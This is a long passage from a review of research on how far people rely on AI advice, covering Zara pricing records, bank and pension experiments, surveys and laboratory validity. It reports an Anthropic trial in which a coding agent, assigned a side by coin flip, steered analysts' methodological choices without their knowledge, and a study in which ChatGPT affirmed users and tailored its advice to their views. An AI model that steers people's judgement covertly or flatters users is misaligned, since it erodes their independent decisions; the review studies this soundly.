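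The work reached the press through MIT's 30 November announcement, Zewe's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026). Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reported that adjusting people's trust had raised the team's performance by 2.6 points in a test. That figure is actually an estimate of how much the ChatBench participants would have gained with GPT-4o if they had given its advice the right weight. They would have gained almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8b.

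An earlier theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), suggests training the AI instead, so that it predicts what the person's own information leaves unexplained. The AI's advice would then overlap less with what she already knows, so she would have less information to count twice. Its agreement with her would also be more informative, because it would come from evidence she had not already used.

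## Field experiments and workplace records

Field studies follow people doing jobs they know, sometimes over years instead of minutes. Unlike in a laboratory, though, nobody may ever learn what the best decision was, such as the best price for a coat, and researchers don't control how often the adviser is wrong.

Field studies vary widely in how much control researchers give up. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which workers get advice or what the advice favours. At the other extreme, they analyse company software logs, which record each recommendation and what the employee did with it. Logs can cover hundreds of thousands of decisions, but nothing in them is randomised.

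Some studies combine records with a field experiment. Yang and Wang (2021), in *Promoting Algorithm Adoption in the Presence of Human Experts*, worked with a Chinese mobile platform that helped high-school students apply to college. Students could consult student volunteers or an algorithm, both free. The platform's click records showed that few students tried the algorithm, and that students who consulted volunteers rarely tried it. Testing a remedy required an experiment, so Yang and Wang ran a randomised one to see what sending students information about the service would do.

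### Why an override is hard to interpret

An employee who overrides a recommendation may distrust the software, or she may have information it lacks. A shop manager, for example, may have heard that a street festival is coming, or seen customers put a coat back because the zip sticks. Rejecting advice for such a reason is good judgement, but it looks the same as stubbornness in the log.

Looking at the results doesn't settle the matter. Suppose, in an invented example, that a manager follows a pricing tool on 600 items and overrides it on 400. The items priced by the tool bring in €100 each on average, and the others €90. The overrides seem to have cost money. But she may have overridden the tool mostly on items that were hard to sell, which would have brought in only €85 at the recommended price:

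$$\underbrace{90-100}_{\text{gap in the log}} \;=\; \underbrace{(90-85)}_{\text{effect of overriding}} \;+\; \underbrace{(85-100)}_{\text{harder items}}$$

Each override then gained €5. The log contains the 90 and the 100 but not the 85, because nobody sold those items at the price she rejected. The same problem arises in studies of judges who use risk scores. If a judge detains a defendant with a low score, no one finds out whether he would have come back for trial. Economists have reported that recruiters, radiologists and pretrial judges underuse algorithmic recommendations, and these findings all depend on estimates of the missing outcomes.

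Agreement with a recommendation is also ambiguous evidence of reliance. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) uses several years of pricing records from the clothing chain Zara. The records do not show whether a manager who set the recommended price was persuaded by the tool or already had that price in mind.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara's tool forecasts demand during clearance sales and each week recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. One manager per country makes the final pricing decisions. In a controlled field experiment in all Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, Caro and Gallien (2011) found that the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Zara paid these managers in proportion to the revenue they generated and expected them to follow the tool voluntarily.

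Many Zara managers did not follow the pricing tool's recommendations. In the winter sales of 2010, managers set the recommended price in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owns the stores and in 46.4% of cases in franchise countries. When they departed from the recommendation, they typically cut a price the tool had recommended leaving alone. The percentages may overstate how much managers relied on the tool, since a manager who left a price alone out of inertia would also have agreed with a recommendation to do so.

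Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the managers were sticking to an old habit. Before they had the tool, managers cut a price if the item was not going to sell out by the end of the sale, or if they wanted to merge two price groups to have fewer decisions to make. Both concerns still predicted overrides after the tool was introduced. In own-store countries, where managers overrode the tool 39% of the time, each extra week until an item's expected sell-out date raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and each extra price group raised it by 2.6 points. Managers who overrode the tool usually made deeper cuts and kept fewer price groups than it recommended.

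This counts against private knowledge as the main explanation. The sell-out date was on the tool's own screen, so managers who reacted to it were not using private knowledge. It doesn't rule out private knowledge, because slow sellers may also be the items about which managers know something the forecast misses. The effect is also modest, at about a point per week. In the talk described earlier, Sinchaisri made a much stronger claim about the Zara result, that managers follow pricing AI "only" when products are close to selling out.

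Franchise managers reacted differently to a heavy workload. Each extra price group made them 1.5 percentage points less likely to override the tool, as though they left the harder problems to it. Zara's own managers worked together at headquarters in Spain, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that comparison with peers may have made them more eager to prove themselves.

In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the tool was maximising. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year as a reference point. Zara made each change in every country at the same time, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared the trend in agreement among franchise managers with that among Zara's own managers, who had helped to develop the tool. The 2011 change made no significant difference. After the 2012 change, agreement among franchise managers rose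 by about 9.5 points relative to Zara's own managers.

Agreement rose by 15.3 points in the quarter of franchise managers who had agreed with the tool least and fell by 4.7 points in the quarter who had agreed most. Part of this pattern would probably have appeared without the new screen, because people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be nearer the average in the next. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things may have changed in that time. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the new screen raised agreement, though weaker than a randomised trial would have provided.

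### Advice that makes more work

A worker may also reject good advice because following it is a nuisance. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), the company works in the Tokyo area, and the algorithm automated experimenting with which drinks to stock. Choosing the drinks is close to a real bandit task, since the surest way to learn how a new drink sells in a given machine is to put it there.

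The company rewarded its vending-machine workers for raising sales, yet on average they were reluctant to follow the algorithm's advice. They gave the extra work as the main reason (HKUST, 2022). Players in a bandit task don't have to weigh extra work, because opening one box is as easy as opening another. If a recommendation means an extra half hour of work for a small gain in sales, rejecting it may be sensible for the worker even when it is a loss for the company.

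Workers became more willing to follow the algorithm's advice once it took their own sales forecasts into account. The forecasts may have contained local knowledge that improved the advice, or people may prefer advice they helped shape. The advice may also have moved closer to what the workers would have done anyway, in which case agreement rose without the advice gaining any influence.

### A banker's name on the advice

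In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested whether customers follow an AI more when a human adviser has the final say. The experiment involved a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers used real loans with known outcomes from a lending platform, so they could score every recommendation.

A neural network trained on about 1.06 million past loans predicted whether a borrower would default from seven facts about the loan, such as its amount and the borrower's income. It was right on 73% of loans not used in its training. It then recommended investing if the expected payoff was better than keeping the money, and rated the risk on a seven-level scale.

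The combined banker and AI advice came from 27 bankers, who each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They did not see whether the AI recommended investing. Their ratings and recommendations moved significantly towards the AI's, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were also 3 points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .23).

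In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited customers in two branches. Each customer considered the same ten loans and had €100 from the researchers to invest or keep for each one. Customers made each decision once before seeing advice and again afterward. A lottery chose at least a tenth of the customers to be paid for one of their decisions. Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 got the AI's advice and 42 got the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating. The other 43 got the same advice as the second group, but under the banker's name with no mention of AI.

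Customers who knew a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice an estimated 15.5 percentage points more often than those who got it from the AI alone. On the four loans where both groups saw identical advice, 79.2% of decisions in the banker-and-AI group matched it, compared with 68.3% in the AI group. Customers were no more likely to follow the banker and AI together than the banker alone.

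The statistical model gives each version of the advice on each loan its own baseline. This leaves almost nothing to compare between the two groups on the six loans where they saw different advice, so the 15.5 points also come almost entirely from the four loans with identical advice. Four loans are a small base for conclusions about investments in general, but they provide a clean test of the label.

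The finding about risk rests on particularly little data. The banker's involvement raised agreement by 21.3 points for loans that the advice rated as more than moderately risky. For safer loans, the rise was 9.4 points and not significant. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people look for human reassurance when they are unsure. But each estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

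Yang and colleagues also report that payoffs were 45% higher in the banker-and-AI group than in the AI group. The figure comes from a model of the logarithm of the payoff, which weights total losses very heavily. If a default wiped out the full €100, preventing 8 defaults in every 100 decisions would be enough to produce the 45% but would raise the average payoff by only about €8 per €100. The advice was right on seven of the ten loans, so following it more was probably a good idea, but the gain in euros was much smaller than the percentage suggests.

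In an online follow-up with 100 people, both groups got the same advice and were told it was 70% accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that a banker's involvement works through emotional trust, and they found no evidence that it led people to expect better advice. This matters for regulators who want a human in the loop, because a person's presence may make customers follow bad advice as readily as good. Neither experiment can show whether the effect would last. Customers made all their decisions in about seventeen minutes and did not see how one loan turned out before deciding on the next.

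### Randomising what the adviser favours

The bank randomised who seemed to be giving the advice. Researchers can also randomise the content of the advice, which lets them measure its influence even when there is no right answer. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, and could then revise their allocation.

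The size of the influence is the gap between the two groups' final portfolios, divided by the gap between the two recommendations:

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{aggressive}} - \bar{x}_{\text{conservative}}}{r_{\text{aggressive}} - r_{\text{conservative}}}$$

Here $r$ is what a recommendation proposed and $\bar{x}$ is the average choice of the people who saw it. If two recommendations put 80% and 30% of the money in risky funds, and the groups that saw them ended up 18.5 percentage points apart, the pass-through would be 0.37, about what Choi and colleagues found. Pass-through resembles weight of advice, but it doesn't depend on people's answers before the advice, and changes they would have made anyway cancel out between the groups.

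The advice changed how much risk people took and how many products they held. It made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, which measures expected return relative to risk, so on that measure it would make little sense to call people who changed their portfolios in response "overreliant". But someone's retirement income could still depend on which recommendation they saw.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

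Herdağdelen and colleagues applied the same idea to professional work in a trial that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published in October 2026. Anthropic's announcement, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), starts from the common assumption that experts who hand their work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The trial tested that assumption on 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out cause and effect from data.

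The analysts used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and then recommend a policy. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one of these decisions, which was whether to measure farms' success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs. Another was whether to compare farms' adjusted levels or their changes over time, the approach that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca took with Zara's franchises. A third was whether to assess all the farms in the cooperative or only those enrolled in the programme.

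For every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, the agent could not misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

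The coin flip supplies the baseline that logs lack. Suppose that 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare if left alone. If they all ignored the agent, 90% would match it when it favoured yield per hectare and 10% when it favoured the other option, which averages 50%. The average is 50% whatever the analysts' own preferences are. If $m$ is the match rate, A and B are the two options, and the agent favours each equally often, then

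$$P(A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{agent favours } B) = 2m - 1$$

The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent preferred it. If nobody deliberately chose against the agent, 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently.

Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 6% is how often people changed their minds without any push, which most answer-first experiments don't report. The difference between the two rates is much larger than the switching found in most laboratory studies, perhaps because the agent was doing the analysis as well as advising on it, and because neither option was a mistake that the analyst could catch.

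The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (p = .069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article on the trial, notes that this is a one-sided test, so a conventional two-sided test would give p ≈ .14.

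The agent could still influence the policy recommendation indirectly. The recommendation depended largely on whether the estimated benefit passed a threshold set for the programme, and the four earlier decisions shaped that estimate. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's view on policy and still reach a conclusion that its earlier preferences had made likely. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The trial is therefore a sequential task like the charging game, in which each choice narrows the later ones.

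### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

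This doesn't show that they were hiding anything. They were asked only for their reasons, not where the reasons came from, and people naturally repeat arguments that have convinced them. But a reviewer who read only the written justifications would have had little chance of noticing how much the agent had decided.

TecnoAndroid argues that following a methodologically sound case isn't the same as giving up one's judgement, since both options were reasonable. That is a fair defence of each analyst, because one who was indifferent between two good measures lost nothing by accepting the agent's choice. The harm appears only across many analysts. Fifty people working alone would have chosen a mixture of methods, and readers could have seen whether the conclusion held up under each. If thousands of analysts use the same agent and it usually favours the same method, readers lose that variety and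 can no longer use it to spot results that depend on the method.

Anthropic's usage records illustrate how a log could miss this. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and found that people make most planning decisions and Claude makes most decisions about how to carry them out. An analyst who heard the agent's case for yield per hectare and told it to go ahead would probably be recorded as making a planning decision herself, even though in the trial a coin flip had often made that decision.

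### What a sample of fifty can show

Fifty people are plenty for an effect this large. They made about 200 analytical decisions. Even if each person's four decisions always went the same way, leaving only 50 independent observations, the true match rate would probably lie between about 76% and 96%, well above 50%.

Each person gave only one final recommendation, and each randomly assigned group had roughly 25 people. The gap between 54% and 36% therefore has a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to an effect of 45 points. A trial of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points or more, so the weak result is not evidence that the agent had no effect on the final recommendation. The team also predicted that the agent could lead people to recommend a policy at odds with their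 own estimate. That effect was 23 points, with a p-value of .11, which is not evidence of no effect either.

Fifty people are also too few to learn much about who defers. A comparison of the more and less experienced halves could easily miss a difference of 10 points. The trial also does not show how analysts would treat an ordinary agent. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that the trial's stated limits were that it used only one task and that its agents were deliberately set to support an option. An agent not set up this way might present both options evenly, which would reduce its influence.

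Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 with the agent. But they had chosen their own group and had less experience on average, so the agent may not be the reason for these differences. Comparisons based on logs have the same problem, though the rest of this study was randomised.

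### Does reliance change with experience?

Long records show reliance changing in different directions. Sinchaisri's talk quotes a description of a system that assigns each worker a sequence of tasks every minute. According to that description, experienced workers override the system more often than new ones, sometimes for the better. The talk also cites research finding that radiologists use more discretion as they gain experience. At Zara, by contrast, each extra sales campaign with the tool was associated with about 1.3 points more agreement.

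These results need not conflict, because the workers gained different kinds of experience. Years in a job give people knowledge the tool lacks, and so better reasons to override it, but also more confidence in habits that may be wrong. Using a tool teaches people what it is good at. In records that mix the two kinds of experience, reliance can rise, fall or stay the same.

The Zara estimate is also less reliable than it looks. In the models that control for lasting differences between countries and for differences between campaigns, it is between 27 and 42 points per campaign. No manager's agreement could rise that fast for seven campaigns. Nearly every country gained one campaign of experience per campaign, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the passage of time.

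Records of AI agent use suggest that people delegate more as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises Anthropic's research, people let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of use when they are new to it and over 40% once they are experienced. Part of this rise may occur because people who like the tool less stop using it. Letting an agent act also differs from accepting its advice, since a user may approve everything in advance and then check the result. Anthropic acknowledges that agents are hard to study this way, partly because they change quickly and there is no agreed definition of an agent.

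An employer can get better evidence by controlling which workers gain experience with AI. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao et al. studied workers who booked teachers for prospective students. One group had to book through an algorithm and another by hand, and the researchers tracked performance before, during and after the experiment. Forced use is a way out of the self-perpetuating distrust that Kumar and colleagues modelled. If workers who had to use the algorithm choose it more often once it is optional, they have learned something about it that they would not have found out for themselves.

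Forced use also takes away practice. Sinchaisri's talk includes a warning about loss of skill but no workplace measurements of it, and ordinary records are a poor way to get them. Suppose a clinic's doctors misread 10% of scans before it bought a diagnostic AI, and two years later they misread 14% of the scans they read without it. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may now work unaided only on scans the AI can't handle, which would be the hardest ones.

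To separate these explanations, the clinic would have to withhold the AI on randomly chosen scans, much as Pereg and colleagues hid their teacher's advice on 40% of trials. As with the charging game, it would also need a group of doctors who never had the AI, to show how much doctors improve through practice alone.

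## Surveys and self-reports

Asking people whether they rely on AI advice is the cheapest way to find out. Population surveys ask large samples whether they use AI, how often and for what. Trust questionnaires ask about attitudes toward AI in general or a particular system. Ratings collected after an experiment ask participants about the adviser they have just used, often with a statement such as "I followed the AI's suggestions". Experimenters can check these ratings against records of what the participants did, which pollsters seldom have.

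### Who asks AI for advice

Between May and August 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais*, a Portuguese news report, adds that the advice was about a worry or a decision. It also says that each figure is a median across countries, so small countries counted as much as large ones.

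The figure may be too high for young people in general. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that Gallup did not select participants at random in the 14 countries where it ran the survey online. People who answer online surveys probably use AI more than people who don't. In Kenya and South Africa, interviewers questioned representative samples face to face.

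The 68% also includes anyone who has asked for advice even once. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of the young people had used AI only a few times in the past month or not at all. In a laboratory series, by contrast, most participants get advice on every case.

Other surveys report much lower figures. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) summarises a Pew Research Center survey of American adults. UA.News' *34% опитаних у США зверталися до ШІ-чатботів щодо психічного здоров’я* covers a survey of 1,500 young Americans published in *JAMA Network Open*. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 32.3% of U.S. Respondents Ages 18 to 29 Used AI* (2026) covers a survey published in *JMIR Formative Research* in October.

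| Survey | Who answered | What they used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Aged 15 to 22, 16 countries | Advice on a worry or decision, ever | 68% |
| *JAMA Network Open* | Americans aged 18 to 24 | Mental-health support, ever | 34% |
| *JAMA Network Open* | Americans aged 18 to 24 | Mental-health support, past month | 27% |
| *JMIR Formative Research* | Americans aged 18 to 29 | Information on drugs and other substances | 32% |
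| Pew | Americans under 30 | Emotional support or advice | 20% |
| Pew | All American adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |

Gallup's 68% and Pew's 20% are compatible. Gallup asked about any worry or decision, which could include choosing a phone, while Pew asked about advice and emotional support together. Pew also surveyed only Americans, who were among the lightest users in Gallup's sample.

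Survey results depend on definitions as much as on wording. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) describes a May survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Shimabukuro (2026) questions its headline figure of 27%, because people counted as "AI companion users" if they had used a language model in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, which ranged from amusing themselves to romantic chat and included asking for advice on personal matters. Someone who had once asked how to word an apology to a friend would qualify. The centre then surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 such users. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes them as people who seek advice on important life issues, but some of them were in the sample because they had asked for personal advice.

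None of these surveys can show whether the advice changed a decision. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, it tells them all to leave, and 60 do. If 55 would have left anyway, the advice changed the outcome for a net five people. A survey could count the 100 who asked and the 60 who say they followed the advice, but not the 55 who would have left anyway. People may not know what they would have done without the advice.

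Comparing people who use AI with people who don't cannot by itself show the effect of AI use, because the two groups differ in other ways. In Gallup's data, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting severe loneliness, even after adjustment for other factors. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. Similarly, people who ask a chatbot about a decision may face harder decisions than people who don't.

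### What trust questionnaires measure

A trust questionnaire can cover AI in general or one particular adviser. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* used both kinds. Participants rated 11 statements from a scale of general attitudes towards AI before the task, and rated how trustworthy their own adviser had been afterwards.

People's use of AI often doesn't match their general attitudes toward it. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports for Gallup, in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, that optimism about AI outweighs concern in 37 countries, but adoption and trust vary widely. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that Americans increasingly use AI even for information about their own health, but remain sceptical of AI companies.

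Trust in a particular adviser is closer to reliance, but still differs from it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected some form of self-report. Eight asked about confidence, five used a standard scale of trust in automation, and four used other ratings of perceived trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. People may also have to rely on a system they don't much trust, as when a clerk's office has only one scheduling program.

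Trust scores can still help predict behaviour. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Such a correlation shows who is more likely to follow advice, but not how many of their decisions the advice changed.

### Ratings against recorded choices

The three bandit experiments with human players recorded both people's behavior and their own perceptions of it. After the slot-machine game, Pandya and colleagues asked players to rate the statement "I followed the agent's advice" for each adviser. The horizon-aware adviser got the highest rating, 4.7, ahead of UCB (4.0), the 0.1-greedy adviser (3.8) and the 0.9-greedy adviser (3.5). Yet players switched to an adviser's suggestion only about once in a thirty-pull game.

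A player can truthfully report that she mostly followed the advice even if she rarely switched to it. Suppose her first pick matches the advice in 20 of 30 rounds, and she switches to the advice in one of the other ten. She plays the recommended machine in 21 rounds but visibly changes her mind only once. Earlier suggestions may also have shaped her first picks, as they did in this game. In everyday speech, "followed" can mean agreeing with advice, acting on it or learning from it, and the rating doesn't distinguish between these.

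Players gave the worst adviser, the 0.9-greedy one, 3.5 for following but only 2.5 for trust and 2.6 for usefulness. The game's display probably explains some of this gap. When an adviser had no preference among several machines, for instance because it was choosing at random, the game highlighted all of them. The 0.9-greedy adviser chose at random most of the time, so players would often have matched its advice whichever machine they played.

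In the experiment by Szőcs and colleagues, participants advised on the outline reported following the advice more than those advised on the details did, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The recorded choices showed no difference between the groups. Szőcs and colleagues conclude that people's impressions of their own behaviour were partly inaccurate.

Their statistics support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The regression that produced the 0.6 points also estimated how strongly people's recorded adherence predicted their reported adherence, and both the coefficient and its standard error were exactly zero. Real data almost never produce that result, so the model probably failed to fit, and the 0.6 points may be unreliable too.

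Players also rated the adviser's usefulness after each round. Ratings were about half a point higher when scores were 10 points higher, but only about a tenth of a point higher when players followed the advice 10 percentage points more often. Players who did well therefore tended to credit the adviser, especially in the group that received advice on the outline. That group also scored better, which may be why its members felt they had followed the advice more.

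Bao and colleagues found closer agreement between ratings and choices. At the end of the box game, players rated how useful the advice had been, how much they had relied on it and how much they had followed it. They used sliders from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("very much").

| Adviser | Self-rated following | Rounds matching the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 0.66 | 82% |
| Balanced | 0.67 | 77% |
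| Explorative | 0.54 | 50% |

The group with the lowest match rate also gave the lowest rating. But slider positions can't be read as percentages of rounds, and the ratings differ much less between groups than the match rates do. Someone who compared only the self-reports would conclude that people followed the explorative adviser almost as much as the other advisers.

For individual players, Bao and colleagues compared the ratings with $\rho$, their model's estimate of how many points a recommendation added to a box's value. Self-rated following had a correlation of 0.52 with $\rho$, so each accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. Match counts had a correlation of 0.43 with $\rho$. These correlations don't establish how closely self-rated following tracked match counts, because two measures can each correlate with a third and still be almost unrelated to each other.

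Bao and colleagues take the link between ratings and behaviour as a sign that players decided fairly deliberately whether to follow the advice. That is plausible, but players could also have noticed that they often chose the highlighted box and inferred that they had followed the advice. The habit of reopening a favourite box, which inflates $\rho$ for a steady adviser, could raise the ratings too. Ratings on the three sliders also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 to 0.84) than with $\rho$, so players may have been reporting one general impression of the adviser on all three.

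People's reports of how much they followed AI advice can understate its influence as well as exaggerate it. In the Anthropic trial, most analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but few mentioned the agent.

### A preferred adviser and an unchanged donation

The donation experiment compared ratings with a decision that involved real money. The researchers announced in advance how they would analyse the main results. The final sample was 572 people, but about 150 of them served as human advisers, so only about 420 decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and the malaria charity. The researchers promised to pay out one real prize according to the winner's decision. Participants who had advice stated a provisional amount, chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and then made a final choice, while those in the control group just made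 a choice.

People who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than people who talked to a human did. Each gap was large, at more than 0.9 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant.

The result is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it sounds. The researchers computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the assumption of no difference with how well they fit the assumption of a difference. The data favoured no difference by about 5 to 1 when comparing AI with human advice, but by only 2.4 to 1 when comparing AI advice with none. Donations in the latter two groups differed by £4.60, with a margin of error of nearly £6 either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a £10 drop in donations to a £1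 rise.

The content of the advice was also unlikely to change donations much. When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90. If participants had moved 30% of the way from the unadvised average to ChatGPT's, as people typically do with advice, donations would have risen by about £2, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The human and AI advisers recommended nearly the same thing, so their similar results don't show that people ignored either.

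Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Advice to give £37 might raise the donation of someone who had planned to give £5 and lower that of someone who had planned to give £90. Most people's final amount was close to their first one, but a few changed theirs drastically, including two people in the ChatGPT group who cut their donation by more than £70.

ChatGPT affirmed the participant's actions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested much smaller amounts. They conclude that it had adapted to the user's perspective. A high match rate between its suggestions and people's donations would be poor evidence of reliance, because the participant's own plan had partly determined the suggestion.

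Participants also rated how much the advice had changed their minds. These ratings differed between the human and AI advisers, although donations did not. The difference in ratings was no longer significant when the human-adviser group included only the 64% who believed they had been talking to a human.

The experiment would measure influence much better if researchers randomly told the adviser to argue for giving £20 or £80. They could then calculate the pass-through, as Choi and colleagues did with pension portfolios, and see whether it was higher among people who reported changing their minds.

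## What laboratory results can say about real decisions

Laboratory experiments can show what AI advice changes, but only for the people, the task and the adviser in the experiment. Surveys show only how many people ask for such advice. How well an experimental result applies to a doctor or a shop manager depends on the conclusion a reader wants to draw.

The most cautious conclusion to draw from an experiment is that an effect exists. For example, Bao and colleagues found that players with a steady adviser changed boxes less often than players without one. A bolder conclusion is that a particular mechanism causes the effect, for example that people mistake steadiness for competence. The boldest is that the effect would be the same size outside the laboratory, for example that people would match 82% of a steady shopping assistant's recommendations because the players matched 82% of their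 adviser's.

### An effect, its mechanism and its size

Kessler and Vesterlund's *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015) distinguishes the direction of an effect from its size. The direction carries over to other settings if increasing the cause always moves the outcome the same way and no difference between the settings reverses this. The size carries over only if the effect is proportional to its cause and doesn't depend on other circumstances, which is rare.

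Reliance on advice fails that stricter test even in a simple case. If a person would make the advised choice 70% of the time without advice, and the advice persuades her in a third of the other cases, it raises her rate of agreement by 10 percentage points, as shown earlier. If a professional would agree with her software 95% of the time anyway, and it persuades her in a third of the other cases, it raises her rate of agreement by less than 2 points, an effect in the same direction but a sixth of the size.

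Bandit tasks can also test mechanisms if the payoffs make rival explanations predict different choices. In *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually choose designs by intuition and convention, and have sometimes discovered only after many experiments that their designs could not tell two models apart. Valentin and colleagues instead simulate the candidate models under many sets of payoffs and run the experiment they expect to be most informative. They tested this method on three models of exploration, one of which includes a tendency to repeat the last choice. Their designs identified the right model more reliably than commonly used designs.

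The box game had this problem, because a steady adviser usually names the box that a player would reopen out of habit. The game gives good evidence that steady advice changes behaviour, weaker evidence of why, and almost no evidence of how much it would change behaviour elsewhere.

### Levitt and List against Camerer

Economists have argued for two decades about how far laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that five things besides money influence how people behave in a laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, the size of the stakes, and the fact that participants chose to take part.

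Their evidence comes mostly from games about generosity. In one, players decided how much of $10 to give to a stranger. Under the usual conditions, 46% gave at least $3, but only 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who gave what. In another experiment, sports-card dealers in a laboratory rewarded buyers who offered more money with better cards. At a trade show, where they didn't know anyone was studying them, dealers hardly did this unless buyers could check the quality and might come back.

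According to Kessler and Vesterlund, Colin Camerer replied in 2010 that these features matter less than Levitt and List suggest and that experimenters can change most of them. He knew of no evidence that experiments built to mirror a particular setting fail to predict behaviour there. He also argued that laboratory experiments are easier to repeat and better at establishing causes. He distinguished a "policy view", which needs results that apply to a particular setting, from a "science view", which looks for general principles and doesn't need such results. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered that nobody can draw strong conclusions until more field experiments connect the laboratory with the settings of interest.

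Kessler and Vesterlund reject the last part of Camerer's argument, because a principle that holds only in the laboratory isn't general. They also think the two sides largely agree. Levitt and List accept that the direction of a laboratory effect probably holds outside the laboratory, and Kessler and Vesterlund know of no case where the disputed features reversed an effect.

Kessler and Vesterlund do, however, describe two reversals that had other causes. Charity auctions in which every bidder pays raised more money than other methods in the laboratory, but less in the field, where donors could simply stay away. "Dutch" auctions, in which the price falls until someone buys, earned less than sealed bids in a laboratory where the price fell every second, but more in a field study where it fell by about 5% a day. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute the reversals to important omissions in these particular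 experiments, not to laboratory methods in general. That distinction is fair, but anyone who acted on the laboratory results would still have been misled. Most experiments on AI advice also leave out the freedom to stay away and a slower pace.

Levitt and List's critique of laboratory experiments applies only partly to AI advice. In their model, people weigh money against doing what seems right, so a laboratory setting should distort a choice between slot machines, which has no moral side, less than it distorts a donation. But Levitt and List also cite research showing that participants readily do what they think an experimenter wants. When an experimenter highlights a machine, some players may take it as a request, which would raise measured reliance.

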